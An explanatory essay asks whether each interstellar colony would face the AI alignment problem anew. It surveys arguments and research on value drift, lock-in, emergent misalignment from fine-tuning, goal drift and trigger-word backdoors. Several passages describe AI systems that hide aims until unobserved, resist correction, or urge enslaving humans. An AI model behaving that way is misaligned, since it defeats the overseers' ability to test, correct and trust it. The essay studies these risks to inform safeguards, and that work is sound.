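# Would each new space colony face the AI alignment problem again?

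## The argument that every colony repeats the risk

AI alignment is the task of building an AI that has the aims its makers or rightful overseers intend, so that its mistakes are accidents and not acts against them. People usually discuss it as something humanity has to get right once, on Earth, around the time AI overtakes human ability. In a small literature on the far future, writers ask whether once is enough. If people or their machines settle other stars, each settlement will probably run its own AI, and may alter it, replace it or build more. Some writers hold that every such step carries a small chance of disaster, and that over enough settlements these chances add up to a near certainty.

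### Why misaligned AI worries people

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its aims line by line. They adjust a neural network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the system's behaviour scores well. Then they have to judge, mostly from that behaviour, what the system is trying to do. A system that pursues something slightly different from what they wanted can score just as well. When the system is weak, this is a nuisance, because someone notices and retrains it or switches it off.

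The serious worry concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) gave the usual account of how one would arrive. Machines gradually improve until they match people in every area, and then they start improving themselves, with each round speeding up the next. Nothing in that process guarantees good aims. Brian Tomasik draws a comparison with people in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*. Plenty of brilliant people know very well how farm animals suffer but eat meat anyway, which shows that knowing about something is different from caring about it.

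Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. So a superintelligence with the wrong aims would have a reason, and probably the ability, to resist correction. In this report, such a system is a rogue agent if it acts on its own aims and the colony it arose in can no longer correct or stop it. Most writers focus on human extinction as the outcome. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, also consider futures that contain suffering on a vast scale.

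### Why distance matters

Inside the solar system, distance is no great obstacle to government. A radio message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on the planets' positions. In a review of the book *Dark Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2022) measures distance by the time a message takes. On that measure, the whole solar system is far smaller today than the thirteen American states were in 1787, and those states managed to form a federal government.

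Delays between stars are far longer. The nearest star is a little over four light years away, so getting an answer to a question would take more than eight years. A message across the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years. Historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. This comparison is Kevin Kohler's and appears in a footnote to *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-run consequences of AI. A one-way message to the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long as that three-month limit, though nobody knows how quickly control weakens beyond it.

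Suppose a colony fifty light years away starts building an AI that its founders forbade. The founders hear of it fifty years later, and any ship they send takes at least another fifty to arrive. By then the project will have succeeded or failed long ago. A colony here means a self-sustaining settlement of people or machines that is too far away for outsiders to govern in time, so its founders control only what they put on the ship.

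### The argument in premises

Nobody has set the argument out formally, but its parts are easy to separate.

1. Colonies decide for themselves. Nobody outside can stop a colony's AI project in time.
2. Sooner or later each colony makes a powerful AI, or alters one it already has.
3. Each act of making or altering has some chance of yielding a rogue agent. This chance is the per-build failure rate.
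4. The chances are at least partly independent: success in one colony does not settle whether the next colony succeeds.
5. Therefore, with enough colonies, at least one will almost certainly produce a rogue agent.

The argument depends mostly on the number of colonies. If each colony makes one attempt at alignment, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, then any failure among ten colonies is very unlikely, but a hundred million colonies would have about a hundred failures on average.

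The argument also supports only a fairly modest conclusion, that a failure will happen somewhere. Concluding that everyone will be ruined requires a further premise about what one rogue agent can do to the other colonies, and that premise often goes unstated.

### Deudney and the ban nobody could enforce

The political half of the argument comes from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. In the 2016 interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney compared a settled solar system to an archipelago, with many inhabited worlds, no common authority above them and, in time, several intelligent species, all equipped with very advanced technology. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* credits the idea, which Deudney had not yet developed in a published book, with inspiring a 2018 article by the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Torres concluded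 that every second of delay in colonising space is desirable, but the reason was war. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that the case uses theories of international relations to predict catastrophic conflict between colonies.

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Deudney argued that humanity should give up colonising space for at least several centuries because expansion makes extinction more likely. According to Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he also made a point very close to the argument above, that Earth could not prevent colonies from developing unfriendly AI because they would lie outside its sphere of influence. In a review of *Dark Skies*, the engineer Roy (2020) explains that a ban on a technology is fragile because one isolated settlement is enough to break it, even if Earth and most settlements agree to it.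 Roy is discussing genetic engineering and the merging of humans with machines, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

AI is a minor topic in *Dark Skies*, though. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, finds four big worries in the book, none of them about AI: nuclear war made likelier by weapons in space, an authoritarian world state, asteroids turned into weapons, and a war between Mars and Earth. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* counts six threats, and AI falls under two of them. One is "restraint reversal", the loosening of treaties on dangerous technology, where Al Globus of the National Space Society, in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, lists artificial superintelligence alongside nanotechnology and biotechnology. The other is "monster multiplication", which Globus describes as more teams in more places deploying more new things, some of them deadly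 in unforeseen ways. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023) goes further and says that much of what Deudney opposes is technology only loosely tied to space, including AI. Even so, AI is only one of several technologies the book covers, and Fenwick counts the lack of attention to it among the book's key omissions.

Deudney was also thinking mainly of Mars, the asteroids and orbital stations. On Fenwick's reading, he considered other solar systems out of reach on any timescale worth considering. So he cannot appeal to light delay to explain why colonies would escape control. His explanation is political, and it is open to dispute, since Crawford thinks a federal world government could include space colonies from the start.

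Roy replies instead that dangerous technologies will arrive on Earth whether or not anyone leaves it. That seems right about the first powerful AI, but it doesn't address the many that might follow.

### Stone's sentence and the two claims in it

Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes safety from powerful technology as a challenge that recurs with each new technology. Jordan Stone, then a doctoral student, argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that it recurs with each new place. Stone extends the argument to other stars, where distance really does isolate colonies, and lists AI as a separate entry.

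Stone listed ten kinds of event that might destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation, and guessed the chance that each is possible and the chance that it would destroy the whole civilisation if it happened. Stone gave superintelligence 100% and 80%, and gave vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light, 50% and 100%. Stone then argued that any event with a chance above zero in a given period becomes nearly certain over enough periods, and that this takes less time when hundreds of millions of star systems can each set it off.

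Stone wrote that creating superintelligence "may always be an x-risk, even if alignment has been solved previously" somewhere else. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential.) Stone is claiming both that a new superintelligence can be misaligned even though earlier ones elsewhere were aligned, and that a single misaligned one would defeat neighbours whose own AI is well aligned.

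Nearly all of Stone's supporting argument concerns whether neighbours could stop a destructive superintelligence. Stone argues that destructive power has always outrun the power to defend and construct, so at the limits of technology a superintelligence bent on destruction would beat a benevolent one. Stone gives almost no support for the claim about new superintelligences being built, beyond assuming that new civilisations can arise out of the aligned AI's reach. The motive Stone thinks most likely is a wish to end vast suffering across the galaxy by destroying everything. A machine that somebody builds for that purpose, and that carries it out, has exactly the aims its maker intended. This is misuse rather than a failure of alignment, so better alignment methods would not stop it.

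The doom in Stone's title requires two separate claims to be true: that new builds sometimes fail, and that a failure in one colony would spread to all the others. If builds sometimes fail but colonies can protect themselves, the losses stay roughly in proportion to the failure rate, perhaps one colony in a million, and the rest survive. If builds don't fail, there is no failure to spread. Stone admits to being very uncertain about the claim concerning neighbours, and to holding a minority view that attack would beat defence between stars. Anders Sandberg, in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, says that distance makes you safer. Globus had made a related point against Deudney, that more settlements may well mean more sources of danger, but a threat would have to be much bigger to wipe out all of them than to wipe out Earth.

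### Forethought's "statistical inevitability"

Forethought puts the argument most strongly, in an August 2026 essay. It argues that there may be billions of galaxies, each with millions of settled star systems slowly drifting away from their parent cultures. Even if any given system is very unlikely to go wrong, it is then "a statistical inevitability" that some system will.

Unlike Stone's argument, Forethought's doesn't depend on attack beating defence. Even if each star could hold off its neighbours, the essay argues, a single bad one could still harm the others or its own inhabitants in three ways. It could race to seize unclaimed resources and waste them on the way. It could trigger a physical catastrophe such as vacuum decay, if physics permits one. Or it could create suffering on an enormous scale while the others looked on. Because punishment would come too late to help, Forethought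 wants every ship to carry a guardian AI.

A rogue superintelligence could cause all three harms, but so could a cruel or reckless human government with perfectly obedient machines. The "inevitability" therefore covers a much wider range of events than alignment failure, and we can't use it to estimate how often colonies would lose control of their AI. Neither the essay nor Stone gives a rate for that.

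### What would break each premise

Whether colonies decide for themselves depends partly on whether superintelligence or interstellar settlement comes first. A commenter on Stone's post objected that humanity would almost certainly build superintelligence before it had an interstellar civilisation, and that the superintelligence would already govern whatever people went on to settle. Stone answered that AI short of superintelligence might speed up technology enough to launch a starship first, and that the settlers might later refuse to be governed by an AI. The commenter seems to have the stronger case on timing. The forecast Stone cites, from the prediction site Metaculus, has a median date of 2248 for a crewed interstellar mission, which leaves a long time to build superintelligence first (though AI could bring that date forward too). If a capable and trustworthy AI is in place before the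 first ship leaves, and goes along on every ship, the premise that each colony decides for itself is doubtful.

The argument assumes that colonies will want to make or alter powerful AI. This assumption would fail if the AI they inherit from the civilisations that founded them worked so well for so long that almost none wanted to change it. The proportion that did would have to be tiny, because even if only one colony in a thousand made or altered powerful AI, there would still be a great many attempts across a galaxy.

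Evidence from AI research bears most directly on the failure rate. If builders had a method for proving a new system aligned, and it worked as well in the hundredth colony as in the first, the rate would be zero or close to it. Forethought, writing about its guardian AI, asks for reliability so high that the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future is well below one. For a hundred million colonies that each build one system, that means a failure rate well below one in a hundred million.

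The step from "above zero" to "nearly certain" also has a gap. It holds if the failure rate per build stays above some fixed floor. But if each build makes the next one safer, and the rate drops quickly enough, the total risk can stay small however many builds there are. The argument therefore needs evidence that the rate doesn't drop that quickly, as well as evidence that failure is always possible.

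The argument assumes that colonies succeed or fail independently, and this premise gets the least attention. Forethought notes an exception to its claim of inevitability: if vacuum decay is physically impossible, it is impossible in every star system, so adding systems adds no risk. Parts of the alignment problem may be similar. Whether a training method produces the intended aims presumably does not depend on the planet, so colonies that use the same method may all succeed or all fail. Engineers call it common-cause failure when many systems fail together because of a shared flaw, and it means that counting colonies is not enough to estimate the risk. Evidence that colonies' AIs share most of their design would make it less certain that at least one colony fails, but more likely that they all fail at once.

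### Four ways to get an AI

The phrase "makes or alters a powerful AI" covers very different acts and leaves out colonies that do neither. A ship might reach a planet of another star carrying the complete data for the AI that ran the ship's home system. The settlers could run an exact copy on local computers, with its program and parameters unchanged. They could also create a fork by training the AI further, for example to put their own elected council above the founders' instructions.

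Or the settlers might find the inherited AI too slow for what they want and ask it to design a better one for a kind of computer that nobody at home ever built. The new system would be a successor, meaning that an existing AI did most of the work of creating it. Finally, the settlers might distrust anything sent from home, leave the data unread, and have their own engineers train an AI from scratch on local records, which would be a fresh build. Over a few thousand years, a single colony could easily do all four.

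## Colonies that run an exact copy of an inherited AI

A colony that runs an exact copy of the AI it brought from home doesn't build or modify a powerful AI, so the per-build failure rate doesn't apply to it, at least on the day the settlers switch the machine on. If the founders aligned the system, the colony only has to preserve it. We then need to know whether a file can cross light years, sit in storage for millennia and run for even longer without becoming, in effect, a different AI.

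In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) made the fullest case that this is possible. They asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let an institution, not only a colony, keep its aims for millions or even trillions of years. They think it would, and information storage is one of the parts of their case they are most confident about.

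### How to keep a file intact for a billion years

An AI's program and parameters are stored as a long string of bits, which cosmic rays and ageing parts occasionally flip. The simplest protection is to keep three copies of every bit and use the majority value. Let e be the chance that any one copy is wrong, and suppose that errors in the copies are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, with probability e³. The total is 3e² − 2e³. When e is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion, so keeping three copies makes each bit about 300,000 times less likely to be wrong.

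Flipped bits accumulate, so the computer has to repeat the vote at intervals and correct any copy that was outvoted before a second copy of the same bit goes wrong. Finnveden and colleagues link to a worked calculation for storing a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) for a billion years. It assumes a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day. At that rate, a bit with no backup has a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged. With three copies of each bit and a daily repair, one or two million of the petabyte's bits would still end up wrong. With five copies, the chance that the whole petabyte survives without an error is about 99.99%. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, to protect against earthquakes and technicians' mistakes, takes 25 times the original storage. A colony could easily spare that much storage for the file that holds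 its AI, though hardly for every file it has.

Engineers also have codes that need much less extra data than plain repetition. By the noisy channel theorem of information theory, adding extra data in fixed proportion to the message can make the chance of error as small as desired, provided the message is long enough. This holds for transmission as well as storage, so a colony could receive its AI by radio.

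Running the AI also requires protection from errors, because a mistake in one step of a computation carries into the next. The colony can again use repetition and voting by splitting the computation into parts, running each part on several pieces of hardware, and passing on the most common output. Adding hardware reduces the error rate exponentially, so a computation of w steps needs only about w log w steps with this protection. An AI that runs a thousand times longer therefore needs only slightly more protection per step.

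All of this assumes that the numbers are discrete, as they are in almost all present AI, and that errors are independent. Independence is a fair assumption for stray bit flips but not for large-scale damage. A meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, and no error-correcting code inside that computer can recover them. Keeping copies far apart and replacing each one that is lost protects against this.

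Formation Research, a group that studies how undesirable regimes might become permanent, accepts this part of the argument and finds it alarming. It suggests deliberately adding noise to an AI's parameters, or forcing restarts, so that a bad ruler could not last forever. The worry is reasonable because error correction preserves bad aims as accurately as good ones. Settlers can check that their file matches the founders' file bit for bit, but they can't learn from this whether the founders aligned the AI well.

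### What correct processing can change

This protection keeps data correct and makes programs run correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues note that a system can still change unpredictably by processing data exactly as it should.

An exact copy of an AI can still change, because an AI can learn without any change to its parameters. Today's AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) already do this. An agent writes notes as it works, and the software adds the relevant ones to the model's input for later tasks. An AI that had governed a colony for three centuries would be acting on notes from that whole period, which nobody at home had seen.

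Whether learning could shift the AI's aims depends on how it holds them. If the aims sit in a separate component that learning never touches, the colony only has to protect that component, but Finnveden and colleagues don't think anyone can count on this. Human values seem to be a tangle of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, all of which change with experience. If an AI's values are similar, ordinary learning might occasionally cause value drift, a gradual change in its aims. They think drift would plausibly be exceptionally rare, but they can't rule it out.

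Concepts are an especially difficult case, because a goal can be copied exactly and still become unclear when the AI's picture of the world changes. In 2011 Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis. An agent defines its goal in terms of one picture of the world, then adopts a better picture in which those terms no longer refer to anything. Suppose the founders told their AI to protect "the settlers". Five hundred years later, some settlers have copied their minds into computers and others have merged several minds into one. The AI still has the exact instruction, but the instruction doesn't define who now counts as a settler.

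The founders' tests are also limited, because testers cannot generate every input the AI will meet. Some inputs unfold over such long periods that simulating them would take too much computation. Others are easy to recognise but very hard to produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. An AI that secretly had other aims could behave well until it saw something its testers could not have faked. This is a serious gap for a colony, because nobody can fully simulate several centuries of history around another star.

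### The remedies and what they cost a colony

Finnveden and colleagues grant that individual systems may drift, and ask how an institution made up of them could remain stable anyway. The simplest method is to reset the AI often to a thoroughly tested state. This works well for jobs that need little background, like checking welds on a hull, but is least suitable where experience matters. An AI managing a closed ecosystem would be of little use if it forgot every month what killed last year's crop.

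For important decisions, the colony could boot an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask it to judge. The copy will have had no time to drift, but somebody has to brief it. After a thousand years the briefing will be long, and whoever writes it will have a good deal of influence over the verdict. The proposed solution is to boot many copies, give each the same briefing in a different order, and let them discuss what further copies should be told. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong. Even with these checks, it can be hard to distinguish drift from a sensible response to new facts, because the distinction depends on what the original goal was.

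Supervision allows an experienced AI to keep its memory. Copies with less exposure to the problem watch its work and approve each new design before anyone uses it. They can misjudge some actions as long as they stop the catastrophic ones. This slows work down, since each idea waits until a less informed reviewer understands it, and a colony on an unfamiliar planet needs a lot of new ideas. Tools for reading the AI's internal computations would help. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could develop highly transparent AI. But a colony committed to exact copies can't switch to a more transparent design later, so its founders have to choose one at the start.

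A majority vote among copies of an AI corrects errors in their aims much as it corrects errors in stored bits. If copies with slightly different histories each drift in a random direction, the majority will still be right. A vote doesn't help when the same experience pushes every copy the same way.

A very cautious institution could also refuse to expose its AI to anything troubling and, in the extreme, give up philosophy and new technology. That would remove most of the need to learn. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because a civilisation could stagnate there and survive. New settlers are less able to do this because they live somewhere their founders never did.

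These claims are about what is feasible, and the three writers say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift in practice if it wanted to, but they admit they have no argument that identifies and rules out every source of drift. They also mostly assume an institution with no serious military or economic rival, and many colonies may lack such an institution.

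Distance is a further problem because their scheme works best with one central authority that interprets the goal for all the other systems to follow. Distant stars can't share such an authority, so each colony would need its own interpreters, which may come to hold slightly different values. The three writers argue briefly that colonizing expeditions with stable values can each stay true to the original, and that rules fixed in advance could settle any differences when two expeditions meet. That seems right, but the argument assumes stable values, and achieving them is the hard part.

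### The objection from Ellen and Landry

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who argue that nobody can keep AGI safe in the long run, think error correction is the wrong tool for a system that adapts to its surroundings. They see every method of keeping an AI aligned as a form of error correction, which detects an effect, compares it with a reference and corrects the difference. Bits can be compared with the other copies. But nobody can list in advance what counts as an error for a large neural network or a whole automated economy, and the AI's effects pass through a world more complicated than any model of it.

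They add that machinery whose side effects happen to help it persist and spread will tend to outlast other machinery, whatever its designers wanted. Ellen argues that a self-copying space probe can't both adapt well enough to found a civilisation and remain comparable with its original.

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, answered that this overstates what the codes are for. He said they keep the same program available for eons so that it can evaluate later changes, and that he never meant them to cover everything learning might do. Others have replied that engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by paying for backups, and that an aligned AI would foresee harmful selection and act against it. Landry pointed to Boeing, which had inspections and engineering controls but still had an airliner lose a door in flight. Ellen responded that the claim about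 an aligned AI assumes the ability in dispute.

Ellen and Landry are right that error correction doesn't cover learning, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this. But the dilemma is overstated. A colony can boot the original AI and ask it to evaluate the experienced one's plans, without comparing the two bit by bit. No animal species can consult an unmutated ancestor this way. Selection also needs variants that last long enough to spread, and frequent resets would remove most of them before they could. The harder problem is that the original may not understand the settlers' questions, and this gets worse as the colony moves further from anything the founders knew. That is a good reason to expect some drift, though neither side has estimated how much.

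### Experiments on unchanged models

Researchers have now taken some measurements on present-day agents, which resemble the colony's AI in that their parameters stay fixed while their history grows.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (*Remembering More, Risking More*, 2026) simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university registry, each with a stream of about 4,000 harmless interactions. After every 200 interactions, they froze the assistant's memory and gave it the same 40 test inputs. They counted a violation, such as passing one patient's details to another, only if the same model without memory handled the input safely and they could trace the fault to something the assistant had stored. With memory designs that searched widely through the past, the violation rate climbed to between 0.3 and 0.5. With a design that mostly recalled recent events, it stayed flat, often between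 0.1 and 0.2. Shuffling the order of the interactions changed the size of the effect for some designs but didn't remove it, so the main cause was how much memory had accumulated.

The team chose test inputs that had already caused failures in at least one memory design, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary user would see. On a random set of inputs, the rates were lower but rose in the same way. The team also tested coding agents with access to passwords. Violations rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem.

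Even an aligned AI can have accidents like these, but they show that identical parameters don't guarantee identical conduct. They also give a rough idea of what one of the remedies would sacrifice, since the safest memory was the one that recalled the least. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from stored preferences. A note that the user is impatient or careful with money changed how all eight tested models used their tools, even on tasks where the preference was irrelevant.

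Goal drift is more relevant to alignment. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models managing a fund in a simulated stock market to maximise profit, while news and stakeholder messages pushed them to cut emissions instead. They scored drift from 0 (all the money in stocks that served the instructed goal) to 1 (all of it in stocks that served the other goal). Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at zero apart from small fluctuations.

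Then the team had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and showed them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift and generally made it worse over the next ten steps. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across all the stock-market variations.

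In another test, each model worked towards profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept working towards profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Booting a fresh judge may therefore not get rid of the drift, because a judge that has to read its predecessor's records to understand a case may pick up the drift from them. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025), the earlier study that introduced the stock market simulation, suggests why this could happen, since its agents became more prone to continue whatever pattern they found in the record as it grew longer.

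An AI's behavior may also depend on which other AIs it interacts with. In Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, ten agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 lived in a simulated town for 15 days and committed no crimes. Agents running on the same model did commit crimes, including theft, in a town they shared with other companies' models. These results come from one representative run, and Emergence AI makes no causal claim.

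None of these experiments lasted anything like a century, and most of the models in the goal-drift work are now more than a year old. Newer models drifted less under plain pressure, which suggests that training can reduce drift. But nobody has shown a rate of drift low enough for a galaxy of colonies, and there is no obvious way to measure a rate that low.

### A flaw that every copy shares

Suppose the AI that the founders shipped has a hidden flaw. It behaves well in every test and for centuries afterwards, but it would turn on its overseers if it ever became sure that nobody could stop it. Every colony would have the same flaw. A reset would restore it, and freshly booted judges and supervisors would have it too. In a vote among a thousand copies, all of them could choose the wrong side. These remedies guard against departures from the original, but they do very little about a fault that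 was there from the start.

If the original AI is misaligned, every colony that runs an exact copy has the same flaw. This is a common-cause failure, and it undercuts the premise that colonies succeed or fail independently. If the original is sound, another million colonies running it would add almost nothing to the danger from bad initial alignment.

Relying on the same AI in every colony is a gamble, but it has practical advantages. The founders can put all their testing into one system instead of spreading it over many. Good behaviour in one colony is also some evidence about the AI in all the others, though only for the kinds of situation that colony has met. If a situation that makes the AI fail reaches different colonies at different times, the first disaster might serve as a warning, provided the message arrives before the situation does. To act on the warning, however, a colony would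 have to change its AI, so it would no longer be running an exact copy.

Each colony still faces a smaller risk of its own, because its copy of the AI can drift as it builds up a different history from the others. The risk grows with how much the settlers let the AI remember and how far their lives move from anything the founders tested. To keep it close to zero, they would need an AI that remembers little and a way of life that hardly changes. Over thousands of years, many colonies will probably choose to retrain the AI instead.

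## Colonies that modify an inherited AI

A colony that retrains its AI creates a modified version, or fork, that its founders never tested. Retraining takes far less work than building an AI from scratch, so forks may well become the most common kind of AI in a settled galaxy. Whether a fork needs aligning again depends on how much of the original's good conduct survives retraining.

### What retraining changes

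A language model stores everything it has learned in its parameters. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when they train the model to predict an enormous amount of text. Shorter stages of post-training then turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. An engineer can alter the finished model by fine-tuning it, which means collecting examples of the behaviour the colony wants and running a program that adjusts the parameters slightly to make each wanted answer more likely. A few thousand examples can be enough. The engineer doesn't choose which parameters change, and the same ones encode the model's knowledge of chemistry, its politeness and any aims it has, so training meant to change one of these can also change the others.

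Most retraining would be for routine reasons. An AI that learned farming from Earth's records has to learn what grows under a different sun and keep up with the colony's laws. Some settlers will also want to change the AI's aims. They may have come to hold different values, for example about what they owe to animals, or they may resent that founders who died eight hundred years ago still have a say in how they live.

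### Harmless lessons that weakened refusals

The worry that ordinary retraining might undo alignment goes back to 2023, several generations of models ago. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and helpful answers. Before and after the fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 requests that the developers' rules forbade and had GPT-4 grade the replies for harmfulness. The share given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

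Qi and colleagues suggested that the models had partly forgotten their safety training, or that training to be helpful works against training to refuse. They also tried to repair the models' safety by mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure fell to 21.8% with 250 examples and was 22.1% with 1,000, still far above its starting level.

This kind of damage is limited. A model that answers forbidden requests is too obedient, which would make misuse easier in a colony. It would not be a rogue agent, because it would still do what people told it.

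### Emergent misalignment

A stranger effect came to light in February 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice. GPT-4o without the extra training gave no such answers. The share was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect nearly vanished in weaker models.

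In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had openly asked for it, for example for teaching. A third control group, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad hostility, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. So this is a different kind of damage from the one in 2023. Betley and colleagues think the intent suggested by the examples matters more than their content.

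Suppose a colony's founders required two human signatures before the AI could cut off a district's air supply, and the settlers, short of people, later train it to act on one. Given the founders' rules, thousands of examples of the AI acting on one signature might look like an AI ignoring safety, and training on them might make it reckless in general. If the examples included the settlers' reasons, they might teach only the new procedure. This is a guess from one control experiment, but the way settlers explain a change to the AI could matter as much as the change itself.

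Later teams got similar results from other narrow training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, according to Betley and colleagues. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Betley's team also found that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when a certain word appears in the request. A colony's tests would miss this misbehavior unless they happened to include the word.

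### Why a narrow lesson spreads

According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speakers, or personas, including malicious ones, because it predicts text by millions of different people. Post-training then brings out one of these personas, the helpful assistant. If the new examples all look like the work of somebody malicious, the quickest way for training to make them more likely is to strengthen whatever inside the model represents a malicious speaker. That change also affects how the model behaves on other subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found internal features of this kind, including one for a "toxic persona".

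Researchers have tested this by directly changing models' internal activity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) blocked the relevant part of a mid-sized model's internal activity during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random part of the same size had no effect. But blocking the relevant part also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which a colony retraining its AI would presumably want it to learn.

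The explanation isn't settled. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a rival one, in which fine-tuning wears away the post-training and the model slides back towards its unaligned state. The two explanations predict the same behaviour and differ only in what happens inside the model, but they have different implications for a colony. If bad examples strengthen a bad persona, settlers can avoid trouble by checking their examples. But even retraining on harmless examples will cause trouble once there is enough of it, if any fine-tuning wears alignment away.

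### How much of this is avoidable

Several teams think the danger is overstated. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models mastered their narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, task performance kept improving as misalignment grew. The two results are compatible if a colony accepts somewhat less skill than further training would give.

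Measurement is another weak point. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured misalignment rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Vetter and colleagues found that documents written by people did not reliably cause the effect, but artificial question-and-answer pairs with the same content did.

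Early work also suggested that repair was easy, but later results are less encouraging. OpenAI's team found that a fairly small amount of further training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from an unrelated narrow task. When they mixed secure and insecure code in the original training, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code was insecure. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment that seemed almost immediate depended largely on a superficial property of the examples, apparently their length. Once the team evened this out, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a block on internal features that suppressed misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment returned when training continued.

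Dubiński and colleagues, whose work *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises, showed that later harmless training can hide emergent misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact on requests that resemble the original bad data. Suppose settlers trained their AI on bad data about reactor maintenance, noticed the problem and retrained it. If their tests then left out reactor maintenance, they would think they had fixed the AI even if it was still misaligned on that subject.

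### Alignment that starts in pretraining

If post-training is only a thin layer, developers might do better to instill good values during pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues described aligned models as elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the habits of pretraining. This is a problem if those habits came from the unfiltered internet, but it could protect a colony if the founders had built in good ones from the start.

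In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. About 1% of one model's pretraining text consisted of artificial documents in which AIs behaved well when the stakes were high. Given a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary text. The advantage remained after the team trained the models further on nearly two million harmless exchanges, multiple-choice questions and Python programming, so they saw no sign of elasticity in that test. But when they trained the models on the bad medical, financial and sports advice, all of them became misaligned, and the good documents did not consistently protect against this.

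In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments in the AI's voice, based on a written list of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, much as a colony might. Value alignment weakened in all the models, though those trained with the comments from the beginning remained better aligned than the others. The models also became much less resistant to harmful requests, and on one measure the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data brought the attack success rate back to about 2% and restored most of the value alignment.

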